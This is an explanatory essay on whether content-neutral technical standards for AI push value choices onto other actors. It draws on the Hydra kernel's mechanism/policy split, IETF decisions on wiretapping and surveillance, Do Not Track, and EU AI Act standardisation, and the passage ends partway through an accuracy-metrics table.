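# Whether content-neutral technical standards for AI shift value choices elsewhere

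## Mechanism, policy and neutrality in technical standards

Technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are agreed documents on how to do tasks that many organisations repeat, such as labelling or signing a file or managing a product's risks. Their writers often want to stay out of disputes over what AI ought to do, so they aim for content-neutral standards, which specify a mechanism and state no preference among the policies it can carry out. A mechanism is the part of a system that makes certain actions possible, and a policy is the rule that decides which of those actions to take, and for whom. Critics doubt that writers can separate the two. Some think the hard judgments merely move to people whom nobody is watching, and others think the standard contained those judgments from the start.

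Suppose a newspaper's picture desk receives a photograph of a flooded street with a provenance credential, which is signed data recording where a file came from and how it has changed. The editor's software confirms that the signature is valid, that the picture has not changed since the camera signed it, and that the firm that issued the signing certificate is on the software's trust list of accepted certificate issuers. The editor still has to decide whether to believe the picture, because the photographer may have pointed the camera at a screen or framed one blocked drain to look like a flooded town.

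A phone call might clear up the factual part of the editor's problem. The rest is a value choice, a decision that weighs interests or rights against one another and that technical facts alone cannot settle. The editor has to decide how much doubt to accept when readers need news of the flood tonight. Whoever decided which issuers belonged on the list had already made a judgment too.

### What a technical standard is, and who writes them

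The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, adopts that definition over a wider one from the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, who count any rule from an expert body on the quality or performance of a product or practice, whether it binds in law or only in fact. The wider definition suits the neutrality dispute better, because an industry coalition wrote one of the main standards at issue. Standards also vary widely in detail. The US federal standard for children's car seats, an example in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023),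 runs to over 18,000 words and specifies the temperature at which testers must wash the dummies' clothes, while other standards do little more than define terms.

Most standards are voluntary, so organisations need a reason to adopt them. Sometimes the reason is that products have to work together, as when railways need matching track gauges for trains to run between them. Standards meant to prevent harm usually need outside pressure, and Roberts and Ziosi describe several sources of it. A government can refer to a standard in legislation, which in effect makes it a legal duty. Large customers can require suppliers to hold a certificate. The World Trade Organization (WTO) encourages countries to base technical regulations on international standards where these exist, though its rules leave broad exceptions. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that a standard can become a reference point for "reasonable"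 behaviour, which gives firms that follow it some protection from liability.

Three kinds of standard matter here. An interoperability format specifies how one program writes information so that another can read it. A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs a process, but does not specify what its products must achieve. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. A firm that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, meaning the law treats it as having met the requirements the standard covers. "Harmonised" describes a standard's legal role, so a harmonised standard can also be a management-system standard.

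The organisations that write these documents by agreed procedure are standards bodies, and four of them recur in the debate:

- The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the internet's protocols, and people take part in it as individuals. One of its working groups is developing a vocabulary, a fixed set of categories, in which publishers can express whether AI developers may use their material.
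- The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes the main format for provenance credentials.
- ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, where national standards organisations vote on drafts. It produced ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI.
- CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is a joint committee of the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. It drafts the standards meant to support the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

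### Hydra's scheduler

The terms "mechanism" and "policy" come from operating systems. Between 1971 and 1977, a group at Carnegie-Mellon University built C.mmp, a computer that connected up to 16 minicomputers to one shared memory, and Hydra, the kernel of its operating system. A kernel is the privileged core on which all other programs depend. Wulf, Cohen and colleagues (1974) listed the separation of mechanism and policy among their design principles in *HYDRA* and credited Per Brinch Hansen with arguing for it earlier. Levin, Cohen and colleagues (1975) then devoted a paper to the principle, *Policy/Mechanism Separation in HYDRA*.

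In the 1974 paper, Wulf and colleagues openly state that they want separation to leave "the complex decisions in the hands of the person who should make them", by which they meant the designer of the higher-level system. The design was meant to move the decision, and its designers had a view about who should make it.

The scheduler shows how this worked in practice. A scheduler decides which program runs on which processor and for how long. Time given to one user's program is taken from another's, so any scheduling rule favours somebody. Wulf, Levin and Harbison (1981) explain in *HYDRA/C.mmp* that they divided scheduling by timescale. A part of the kernel called KMPS made the choices that arise every few milliseconds. Programs outside the kernel, called Policy Modules, made the slower choices, over a large fraction of a second or more. Several Policy Modules could run at once, each in charge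 of its own set of processes (roughly, running programs).

A Policy Module passed a process to KMPS with settings for its priority, the length and number of its time slices, the processors that could run it, its memory limit, and how long it could sit idle while waiting. In the book's example, a module hands over a group of processes with equal priority and allots each one thirty one-second slices. KMPS always ran the highest-priority processes first and rotated among equals. When a process used up its thirty seconds, KMPS stopped it and left a message in a mailbox with the reason, the resources it had used and some figures on how busy the machine was. The module then chose whether to restart the process, and with what settings.

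The designers could not leave every decision to users' modules. A module might contain bugs or be malicious, one module might take over the whole machine, and calling a module for each tiny decision would have been far too slow. Wulf and colleagues therefore call the separation a compromise, and they admit that a kernel mechanism of this sort is a "parametrized policy". "Highest priority first, then take turns" is already a scheduling policy, and the modules only set its parameters.

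Some policy stayed in Hydra's kernel. The 1975 abstract by Levin and his co-authors describes a kernel made "(almost) entirely of mechanisms", in which the remaining policy decisions only arbitrate between conflicting requests, and only as far as fairness requires. Hydra guaranteed shares to modules. A student reviewer on *Policy/Mechanism Separation in Hydra* (2015), a University of Wisconsin–Madison course page about the paper, pointed out that one module may have many processes and another very few, so treating modules equally can starve the processes in the crowded one. Equal shares per module and equal shares per process are both defensible, and the kernel had to choose between them.

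The 1981 retrospective goes further, reporting that decisions about memory were so closely tied to scheduling that the modules had only limited control over them. It judged the cost of separation in Hydra "too high", but Wulf and his two colleagues disagreed about the cause. Some thought the kernel should have had more discretion over memory, with the modules in a more advisory role, while others wanted to give the modules more control. They still believed that an efficient separation was possible in principle, but wrote that "we did not achieve it". Their account carries weight because they had the most reason to defend the idea, although it concerns one experimental machine that switched slowly between protected programs. Hardware has since improved, but *Policy/mechanism separation in the Warehouse-Scale OS* (2023) still describes part of the memory allocator in Linux as a "jumble of policy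 and mechanism".

Another reviewer on the University of Wisconsin–Madison page noted that "mechanism" and "policy" are relative terms, and asked who draws the line between them. KMPS's rotation rule was a mechanism to someone writing a Policy Module, but a policy to anyone whose process was waiting. Similarly, the trust list in the photograph case is part of the checking machinery to the editor, but a harmful policy to a certificate issuer whom the list-keeper has left off.

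### What neutral means

If the line moves with the observer, "neutral" needs a definition that fixes the point of view. A mechanism is neutral over a set of policies if people can carry out each policy in the set with it at comparable cost. To put a number on "comparable", write c(p) for the cost of carrying out policy p with the mechanism. The mechanism is neutral over the set P to within a factor k if

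c(p) ≤ k · c(q) for every p and q in P.

When k is 1, all the policies cost the same. When k is 50, the most costly policy costs fifty times as much as the least costly, and most people will end up with a low-cost one whatever they would have preferred. If users cannot carry out some policy in P at all, its cost is infinite and no finite k is large enough.

Neutrality is a matter of degree, and it is relative to P. Adding a policy to P can raise k but never lower it. Any mechanism is therefore neutral over a small enough set, and no useful mechanism is neutral over every conceivable policy, so the statement that a standard "is neutral" is incomplete until someone names the policies. Choosing which policies belong in P is itself a judgment, and often a contested one. A large k is also weaker evidence against a mechanism than it looks, because some policies are burdensome under any design.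 An editor who insists on phoning every photographer will spend the time whatever the file format. The fair comparison is with the burden of the same policy under another workable mechanism.

In designing the Hydra kernel, Wulf and colleagues treated protection as a mechanism and security as a policy. They kept "ownership" out of the kernel's protection system because building it in would have ruled out some kinds of secure system. This widened the range of security policies users could build, but their 1981 book lists one of the consequences as an unsolved problem. Since nobody owned an object, it was very hard to know whom to charge for storing it. The same design decision made the kernel more neutral over security policies and less neutral over billing policies.

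People confuse this meaning of "neutral" with two others. One comes from American free-speech law, where a restriction is content-neutral if the government's reason for it has nothing to do with the message. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld New York City's control over sound volume at a Central Park bandshell and held that such a rule is neutral even if it incidentally burdens some speakers more than others. The legal test depends on a rule's purpose, while the definition above depends on whether the rule burdens people unequally. A provenance format that treats all pictures alike, whatever they show, could meet the legal test and still be much harder to use for a photographer who has to stay anonymous than for a news agency.

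Neutrality can also refer to procedure. The WTO's principles for international standards, as the Ada Lovelace Institute summarises them, call for a process that is open, transparent, impartial and based on consensus. These are good requirements for a committee, but they concern how a standard is written. A fair committee can still agree on a format that makes one policy easy to implement and its rivals impractical, and a single company with no real procedure can publish a tool that serves a wide range of policies equally well.

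### Shift, embedded value and lock-in

The complaint that neutral standards "shift value choices elsewhere" runs together three claims, and each can be true while the others are false.

Shift occurs when a value choice moves from the standard to another actor, such as a firm, a list-keeper, an auditor or a court. To show that it has occurred, one has to identify that actor and the decision they make. Both are easy to identify in the case of the editor with the flood picture and in Hydra, where the shift was deliberate. Whether a shift is welcome depends on who receives the choice, whether they know they have it, and whether anyone can hold them accountable for it.

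An embedded value is a value choice contained in a standard's own definitions, categories, metrics or defaults. The evidence for one is a reasonable policy that the standard makes difficult or impossible, or a number that cannot be derived from technical facts. American employment regulators use a rule of thumb that treats hiring one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group as a sign of discrimination. The four-fifths figure does not come from any measurement, so a standard that used it as a pass mark would embed a value. It would shift very little of the value choice elsewhere, because the standard would already have made that choice for firms. Less obvious cases are common in AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute asks whether the "representativeness" of a dataset, a term in the Commission's request for AI standards, is a mathematical property, a legal issue or a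 moral question.

Lock-in occurs when a worse standard persists because leaving it is too expensive or difficult. This can happen even if the standard embeds no values. A railway gauge can outlast a better one because relaying the track is ruinously expensive. Long use doesn't prove lock-in, since people also keep standards that serve them well. The evidence has to show wide adoption, a substantial barrier to leaving, and an alternative that users would prefer if switching took no money or effort. Hydra avoided lock-in within its own system by running several Policy Modules side by side, so a user who disliked one scheduler could try another without persuading anybody else to move. Interoperability formats rarely allow this, because their usefulness depends on other people using them too.

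Adoption is the easiest part of the lock-in claim to check for AI standards, and so far it is patchy. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who reported that uptake of international AI standards was generally low, with the exception of ISO/IEC 42001, which organisations were beginning to use. One reason they gave for the low uptake was competition from similar documents by industry consortia and government institutes. A firm that can pick among several overlapping documents is not yet locked into any of them, though a law that favours one could change that quickly.

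## The case for keeping value choices out of standards

People who want a standard to specify only the mechanism usually know that this moves the value choices elsewhere, and many of them, like Hydra's designers, intend it. The fullest record of their reasoning comes from the IETF, whose participants have debated the question in public since the 1990s. The IETF publishes numbered documents called Requests for Comments (RFCs). Some RFCs set technical standards, while others record a policy or only the opinion of a committee.

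### The wiretapping refusal

In 1999 an IETF working group was writing a protocol to connect the parts of a distributed telephone switch. Makers of telephone equipment had long built in wiretapping features for law enforcement, often because the law required it, and some participants raised the idea of adding them to the new protocol. The IETF had never standardised anything of the kind. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves IETF documents, opened the question to everyone on a new mailing list. In its opening message, *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept*, the IESG raised the best objection to refusing. It asked whether, if these functions had to exist, it would be better for the IETF to write them, so that they were as secure as possible and left a reliable audit record.

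Nearly 500 people joined the list, and twenty-nine spoke at the Washington meeting that followed. Very few strongly supported the feature and many opposed it, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained in the show of hands. In May 2000 the IETF announced in *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (RFC 2804; IETF, 2000) that it would not consider wiretapping requirements when making standards.

One of its reasons was that interception laws vary widely between countries, so a body whose authority covers a single legal system is better placed to design for them. Most of the others concerned security. A wiretap has to work without alerting the sender, so a system that allows one can, at best, guarantee privacy only while nobody is using the tap. Support for wiretapping also makes a protocol more complex, which tends to produce security flaws.

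The IETF's leaders declined to say whether wiretapping was wrong. They wrote that participants did not agree on this and that a protocol cannot detect the morality of an act "on the wire". They even left legality out of their definition of wiretapping.

This is the position at its most persuasive, because people who disagreed about the police could still agree about the protocol. But the result was not neutral in the sense of making rival policies about equally easy to carry out. One policy might be that the police may listen with a warrant, and another that nobody but the callers may listen. If both callers encrypt, the police cannot listen even with a warrant, and the IETF's leaders saw no engineering solution that would change this. If the protocol contains a tap, nobody can guarantee that only the callers are listening. The technical facts were enough to establish that a protocol could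 not fully serve both policies, but not to settle which one to give up. The IETF chose privacy and restated its belief in widely available strong cryptography. The practical effect in 2000 was smaller than it sounds, since most people did not encrypt and ordinary network tools already gave the police plenty of opportunities to listen.

Work on wiretapping continued without the IETF. In 2004 the network equipment maker Cisco published its own architecture for lawful interception as an RFC, and the IESG attached a note referring readers to RFC 2804 for why such designs are vendor-specific. Legislatures still decided whom the police could tap, but a manufacturer designed the tap. Cisco did at least describe its design openly, as the IETF had urged in 2000.

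Brian Carpenter chaired the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), the IETF's committee for long-range technical direction, when it issued the wiretapping policy. He later described the practice more bluntly in *IETF mission* (Carpenter, 2003), an email to a discussion list. He denied that participants' personal values were a test for new work, but said that when a clear majority of the engineers share a view, the IETF may decide that some topics are inappropriate for standardisation. That seems to differ from acting on personal values only in that many people share them.

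### Designing for variation

The telephone protocol left no room for both sides to get what they wanted, but another part of the internet tradition tries to make such room wherever possible. *Tussle in Cyberspace* (Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues, 2002) starts from the observation that the internet's users no longer share a purpose. For example, rights holders want to stop music fans from swapping recordings, and governments want to listen to conversations that people want to keep private. The paper calls these contests "tussle" and tells engineers, "You are designing a playing field, not the outcome." Its main advice is to design for variation in outcome, so that results can differ from place to place and the parties fight within the design instead of breaking it.

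Following this advice means separating contested functions from uncontested ones. Domain names combine the two. The same name identifies a machine and expresses a trademark, so trademark disputes have entangled the system that computers use to find each other. The advice also means giving each party a choice. Email users can pick the servers that send and hold their mail, so they can leave an unreliable provider or look for a better spam filter. Clark and his co-authors admit that inexpert users may find choice a burden, and they expected other companies to offer ratings and pre-configured software. In practice, whoever sets the defaults then makes the choice.

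The paper states that "There is no such thing as value-neutral design." One of its examples is a home broadband contract that forbids customers from running a server unless they pay the business rate. Tunnelling software hides what a customer is running, so an engineer who designs it shifts power from the provider to the customer.

Clark and colleagues also discuss the separation of policy and mechanism, citing the 1975 Hydra paper as an early statement of the principle. They call it perhaps too simplistic, because a mechanism limits the range of policies that anyone can choose. They keep it anyway because even an incomplete separation stops one dispute from spreading into another. Hydra's disappointing results do not damage this argument, which requires the separation only to contain disputes, even if imperfectly.

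They also openly favour designs that let users, rather than service providers, choose applications and services. They reject the complaint that this is a bias towards "the little guy", arguing that user choice drives competition and change. A broadband company could reasonably reply that its opponents had written the rules.

### Four reasons to leave policy to policymakers

Mark Nottingham, standards lead at the internet company Cloudflare, makes the most developed recent version of the case in *Bridging the Gap Between Standards and Policy* (Nottingham, 2025). His social media profile lists him as a member of the IAB and co-chair of the IETF's AI preferences group (Nottingham, 2026). He addresses governments that want a standards body to supply the technical means for a policy goal, and gives four reasons why this tends to fail. None of them depends on technology being neutral, and he concedes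 that policy decisions are rarely "cleanly separable" from the technology.

In *There Are No Standards Police*, Nottingham (2024) argues that because nobody has to use an internet standard, a bad one can fail without doing much damage. He estimates that for every success such as HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, hundreds of published documents never caught on. If a law requires a standard before people have chosen to adopt it, the firms bound by the law come to the committee to fight instead of to cooperate, and the committee has to get the standard right the first time. He prefers what happened with web accessibility, where the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's standards, began work many years before regulators, as far as he knows, considered building on it.

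This is a good argument about timing, but it applies equally to laws that involve no great conflict of values. It also gives a government no reason to avoid a contested standard that most of the market already uses. The argument works best if firms are about equally free to refuse a standard, and Nottingham doubts that they are. Nottingham (2026), in *The Power of 'No' in Internet Standards*, argues that the purest form of power in standards is declining to implement one. He recalls an engineer at a very large technology company who publicly announced that its product would not support a specification, clearly implying that the working group shouldn't bother with it. Nottingham (2023), in *Technical Standards Bodies are Regulators*, also points out that a widely adopted standard is in effect mandatory, because everyone else follows it. So when governments hold back, the value choice may pass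 to the company that controls the browser or the operating system.

Nottingham's next reason is that the IETF's consensus process often produces no decision when participants' values collide. The chair of a working group judges whether there is "rough consensus", which takes more than 51% but not unanimity, and the group does not vote. He thinks this works when people weigh technical arguments or apply principles they share.

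The history of Do Not Track supports him. A W3C working group had the task of defining mechanisms for users to express their preferences about web tracking, according to the notice closing the group (xueyuan, 2019). The mechanism was a short browser signal that websites were free to ignore, as Consumer Watchdog pointed out in 2013, yet the participants still could not agree on what it should mean. *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013), a client note from the law firm Perkins Coie, reports that the advertisers proposed limiting how long companies could keep the specific addresses a user had visited, while letting them keep recording presumed interests such as travel. The group rejected this after nearly two years, thousands of emails and eight meetings in person. W3C defended the decision in *Establishing the Meaning of Do Not Track*, noting that consensus does not mean unanimity.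 The advertisers' alliance walked out, calling the group "a forum that has failed".

Nottingham (2024) also gives a counterexample in *Consensus in Internet Standards*, a dispute over QUIC, a newer protocol for carrying web traffic that hides much of what network operators used to see. Operators wanted some information back, and privacy advocates objected. They settled on the "spin bit", an optional bit that helps an observer measure delay. Neither side liked the result, but both accepted it. The compromise was possible because each software maker could decide whether to include the bit, so the standard left part of the choice to them. Do Not Track could not be settled this way, because a signal is useless to its sender if each recipient can choose what it means. Consensus can therefore handle some value conflicts, mainly those where people can accept different answers side by side.

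Another reason to keep value choices out of standards, which the IETF had already cited in 2000, is that countries differ. A global standard that followed one country's law would be wrong for the others. Engineers can sometimes build the differences into the design. In October 2025 the IAB and W3C held a workshop on keeping children away from some online material. *Report from the IAB/W3C Workshop on Age-Based Restrictions on Content Access* (RFC 9998), by Nottingham and Thomson, describes how participants divided the job into four roles. A verifier establishes whether a person is in a given age range, an enforcer blocks access, a policy selector determines which rules apply to that person, and a rater decides which content needs restricting. Countries with different laws could in principle share a verifier but have different policy selectors and raters.

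But some participants warned that age-check systems could grow into a tool for wider identity enforcement, and the workshop aimed partly to avoid infrastructure that others could repurpose for censorship. Harsh governments can use a flexible mechanism too. In 2000 the IETF responded to differing privacy laws by making connections as free of security loopholes as it could for everyone, which suits some legal systems far better than others. National differences are therefore a reason not to copy one country's law into a protocol, but a much weaker reason to expect the protocol to be neutral between laws. National differences are also a weaker objection to a committee that drafts for a single law, as CEN-CENELEC does for the AI Act. RFC 2804 recommended sending the work to bodies of roughly that kind.

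Nottingham's last reason is legitimacy. Legislators answer to voters, while a standards body has no electorate and earns its authority through its expertise and the success of what it publishes. He accepts that internet standards change society, and he does not object when private actors do this by coordinating within the law. He objects to a government handing a contentious decision to an unrepresentative technical committee.

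This reason bears most directly on value choices, and it holds even where consensus comes easily, because agreement within a committee does not make it representative. Its weakness is that a standard affects users regardless of who asked for it. Nottingham's 2023 essay itself classes standards bodies as regulators, which shape behaviour by limiting what is possible. He advises them to argue from their expertise, citing as an example the IETF's position on mass surveillance, which he describes as expressed in technical rather than value-driven terms.

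### The values the IETF admits to

*Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014, RFC 7258) sets out the IETF community's consensus that indiscriminate surveillance on a very large scale is an attack. It uses "attack" in a technical sense, to mean behaviour that subverts the intent of the communicating parties without their agreement, whatever the motive. Benevolent watchers and criminals use the same techniques, so a protocol cannot stop one and admit the other. Designers should therefore make such monitoring much more expensive or infeasible for everyone. Legal and political questions are out of scope.

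It is a technical fact that a protocol cannot tell watchers apart, but RFC 7258's definition of "attack" contains a value choice, that the intent of the people communicating should prevail over the watcher's purpose. Bortzmeyer's French commentary, *RFC 7258 : Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (2014), approvingly calls the document "100 % politique".

*A Mission Statement for the IETF* (RFC 3935; Alvestrand, 2004) states that "The Internet isn't value-neutral, and neither is the IETF." The values it names include openness, fairness and giving power to users at the network's edge. It adds that these values have little to do with what technology makes possible and much to do with what engineers choose to create. It also limits the IETF to subjects on which it has, or can gather, the competence to write sound standards, and it disclaims any attempt to mandate or police their use. Those limits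 keep some subjects off the agenda, but they do not make the IETF's treatment of the rest neutral.

*The Internet is for End Users* (RFC 8890), which Nottingham wrote on the IAB's behalf in 2020, argues that the IETF should favour end users when their interests conflict with other parties'. This is the IAB's advice, not a rule that the whole IETF adopted. The document admits that engineers have no unique insight into what is good for users and tells them to consult the people affected. It also leaves each working group to decide what counts as harm. Publishers and readers can both be end users, so the ranking gives little help when they disagree.

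On this view, a standards body may act on values that its participants broadly share and that bear on its expertise, such as the confidentiality of a connection, but it should not settle disputes that divide its participants or that belong to legislatures. This is defensible, but the body decides which questions it may settle, and a technical judgment can settle much of a dispute that should be left to others. In August 2026 the IAB advised governments to specify outcomes for age checks and leave the technology open, according to iTnews' *Internet Architecture Board says service-level age checks 'will fail'*. The board also said that checks on the user's device were the most promising approach. Apple and Google have already shipped such checks, and neither company's version is an open standard. The IAB asked for open interfaces so that no vendor becomes indispensable, but its advice would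 still give device makers a larger part in deciding how a country keeps its children off a website.

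## The case that no standard is neutral

The IETF's leaders admit that their protocols serve some values over others, but they still try to keep political disputes out of standards. Some critics reply that this cannot work, because anyone who defines a standard's terms has already taken a side. Others, such as the Washington think tank ITIF, reject even the IETF's admission. ITIF's *Europe Goes Protectionist on Global Technical Standards* (2023) attacks the EU for wanting to write its own AI standards to promote European values, arguing that "values are not built into standards" and that the EU is free to impose its values through regulation.

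### From definitions to interests

Critics argue that every standard favours some interests over others, which follows if three premises are true. First, the writers of a standard must define its terms, or readers will apply it in different ways. Second, every definition excludes something, since one that excluded nothing would give the reader no information. Third, whatever the writers exclude matters to somebody, so excluding it favours some interests over others.

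The first two premises are close to true by definition, so the argument depends mostly on the third. Bowker and Star (1999) hold it without exception in *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification and its consequences. They write that each standard and each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They consider this inescapable and not bad in itself, but dangerous because it is an ethical choice that people rarely see being made.

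*Sorting Things Out* gives the example of the American immigration service classifying some races and classes as desirable residents. The resulting quotas favoured affluent people from northern and western Europe over people from Africa and South America, especially the poor. That decision was clearly not just technical. The book also includes cases that look innocent, such as the American market choosing VHS videotapes over Betamax, and argues that long-term collective choices like these also carry moral weight because they move jobs from one region to another.

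These examples support the third premise to very different degrees. The immigration categories ranked people, so officials did harm by applying them correctly. The videotape standard was far from neutral over who got to sell video recorders. Betamax's makers lost their market, and some households were left with machines for the losing format. But the standard was roughly neutral over what people could watch, since much the same films were available on either format. The critics are right that somebody lost, but whether the loss matters to a particular dispute depends on which policies are at stake.

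### Bridges and tomato harvesters

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner made the best-known case that technical designs can settle political questions. His first example was about two hundred overpasses above the parkways of Long Island, New York. Citing a biography of the planner Robert Moses, Winner reported that Moses had them built low, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, to keep out twelve-foot-tall buses. Poor and black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, would then have trouble reaching the public park at Jones Beach.

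In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) found that the story of Moses's intention rested on two conversations in the biography. American parkways generally barred buses and lorries already, so Moses could hardly have admitted them even if he had wanted to. Long Island also had a railway and a fairly dense network of ordinary roads, though Moses did veto a rail branch to Jones Beach. If Joerges is right, a traffic rule kept buses off the parkways and the bridges merely matched it. The bridges could still have mattered later, because repealing a rule costs a parks department far less than raising two hundred overpasses.

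Winner's argument does not depend on anyone intending harm. He pointed out that buses, pavements and plumbing had shut many disabled people out of public life, mostly through long neglect rather than by design. His fullest example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost. Winner knew of no one who had accused the developers of a plot. A standards committee is more like these researchers than like Moses as Winner describes him, since its members may simply want a workable document and still write one that only large firms can afford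 to follow.

Winner also separated the decision to have a technology at all from decisions about its details. A committee can argue over the fields in a label format without asking whether machine-readable labels should exist. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made a similar criticism of content labels for the web. Winner also distinguished technologies that people could have designed differently, such as the harvester, from those that demand a particular kind of authority. His clearest example of the second kind is the atom bomb, which needs a rigid chain of command under any government. Most AI standards are like the harvester in that their writers had alternatives, so it makes sense to ask why they chose one over another.

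### Size, permanence and the alternatives

The general argument doesn't establish how much a standard affects anyone's interests. It shows only that k, defined earlier as the burden of the most burdensome policy divided by that of the easiest, is not exactly 1. A format that makes one publisher spend an extra minute on each file has a k above 1, and so does a format that makes anonymity impossible. Because the argument applies equally to both, readers need evidence about the particular standard to judge which to worry about.

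It also leaves open how long the effect lasts. Winner thought that people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, and that investment and habit then fix their choices. That is often true of roads but less true of standards documents, many of which nobody adopts and any of which a committee can revise. But reversing a design does not always reverse its consequences. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed new moulding machines at his Chicago reaper factory while he was fighting the moulders' union. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the company abandoned them after three years, by which time the union was gone.

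A standard's bias does not show that an alternative would be better. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) defend private standards as a "second-best" way to govern AI. They cite the economist Harold Demsetz's warning against rejecting an arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. They note that the people with the deepest technical knowledge often have interests that diverge from the public's, while the people best placed to represent society often lack the knowledge to write workable rules. They therefore compare standards mainly with government regulation as it exists, and they prefer standards. Their defence does not depend on neutrality, since they expect standards to steer AI towards socially desirable ends. But comparing a standard with a statute requires knowing whom each one favours, so their defence still needs the critics' work.

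### Where the draft AI Act left the choices

The law professor Alicia Solow-Niederman applies this argument to AI in *Can AI Standards Have Politics?* (2023). Drawing on cases from the EU, China and the United States, she argues that AI standards are neither objective nor neutral, because people make them within particular institutions and under political and economic pressure. She adds that regulators like standards because they seem to offer one best formula that anyone can copy, so regulators have less reason to copy a standard once they admit that it reflects its makers' choices. This problem is worse for standards meant to prevent harm than for interoperability formats, because a railway company can match its neighbour's gauge without believing that the gauge is best.

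Even with evidence that a standard's authors had interests, a critic has to read its clauses to see which ones serve those interests. Michael Veale of University College London did something close to this for the European Commission's original draft of the AI Act, which left much of its detail to standards bodies. His *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act* goes through five of the draft's articles and lists choices that the writers of the supporting standards would face.

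| Article of the draft | What it demanded | Examples of what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Providers identify risks and judge the remaining ones acceptable | Whether to count risks to groups as well as individuals; whether a demeaning stereotype counts if it costs nobody a job or a loan |
| 10, data | Data that are "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete" | How much evidence an assumption needs, such as the assumption that school grades measure achievement, and who judges it |
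| 12, record-keeping | Systems log events while they run | How much data firms may collect in order to watch for risks |
| 14, human oversight | People can interpret the output and override it | How unsure a system must be before it warns the user |
| 15, accuracy | An "appropriate level" of accuracy | Which performance metrics are permissible; whether a test in simulated conditions is enough |

Veale warns that checks for bias are only the most visible of these choices, not the core of the problem. Deciding what to log is another such choice. To notice that an AI system is undermining the right to good administration, for example, someone has to record a great deal about how officials treat people. A standard that demanded thorough monitoring could therefore give firms a legal basis for collecting huge amounts of data, which would reduce the privacy of the same people whose rights the logs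 protect.

On human oversight, Veale asks whether a user should see a red warning when a system is 80% confident in its output. Veale argues that a committee makes a very value-laden decision if it sets the confidence level for such warnings, but is "not really placing a standard on the market at all" if it leaves the level to providers.

A committee could write a real standard without choosing when a system should warn people. It could require the system's confidence to be calibrated, meaning that when the system reports 80% confidence it is right about 80% of the time. Testers can check that without deciding when a user ought to worry. The committee could also require each provider to state the level at which its system warns people, but somebody at the provider would still have to choose that level.

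Veale's argument also applies to standards that let providers choose their own level. Because of the presumption of conformity, a critic has to show that a firm following a harmonised standard broke the law. By allowing that choice, a committee decides that the law will give every provider the benefit of the doubt, whatever level it picks. That is a value choice about who should carry the burden of proof, even if the standard contains no numbers. The argument applies only where a law attaches this benefit to the standard, so it would not apply to a purely voluntary calibration standard.

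Veale thinks it would be ridiculous to apply one standard to a lie detector, a system that helps judges and a system that monitors a telephone network. But writing a separate standard for each would mean answering more of the contested questions, and he doubts that standards bodies should do that, because they represent non-technical interests very poorly.

### Tests that stand in for standards

A company can also adopt a value choice by adopting a test. AI evaluations score every system on the same tasks, so the scores look impartial. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that companies and governments describe evaluations as though they were standards, which gives them undue authority. In other fields, people agree on a standard before testing products against it, but in AI the tests often come first and take the place of an agreement.

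One of Abdu and Jacobs's examples is a safety leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where visitors can tick boxes for "Ethics", "Fairness" and "Privacy". Somebody decided what the test behind each box would count as ethical or fair without negotiating those definitions with the people affected. A company can also choose which of many rival tests to advertise. Abdu and Jacobs conclude that authority is moving from regulation to evaluations, and from specialists in fields such as civil rights and consumer protection to AI experts, many of whom work for the companies whose products the tests assess.

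Their essay identifies both the decision that shifts and the people who receive it, as a claim of this kind should. But its evidence is mostly about how people talk, and some of that talk can be read another way. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telling the US Senate that the science of testing AI was in its infancy compared with testing for aircraft and cars, and they take this as an argument for delaying regulation. In the same passage, however, Amodei asks for funding for measurement research so that a testing and auditing regime would work.

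Abdu and Jacobs think that turning evaluations into formal standards would not solve the problem, because the new label would only make the evaluations more authoritative. They want agreed standards to come before the tests, and people who represent the public interest to take part in both.

### What counts as accurate

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as many of those used in medicine, hiring or policing, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". Even this apolitical-sounding requirement leaves the provider with decisions to make before it can claim to comply. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, April 2026) examines those decisions, using software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, as its example. It begins with an app that advertised "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare in the general population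 that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

The paper identifies four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on, and what score is good enough. To see how much depends on these choices, suppose a provider tests two systems on 1,000 people, 50 of whom have a disease.

| | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Sick people found | Alarms that were right |
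|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 40 | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| System B | 2 | 98 | 90% | 96% | 33% |
| A program that always says "no" | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0% | none raised |

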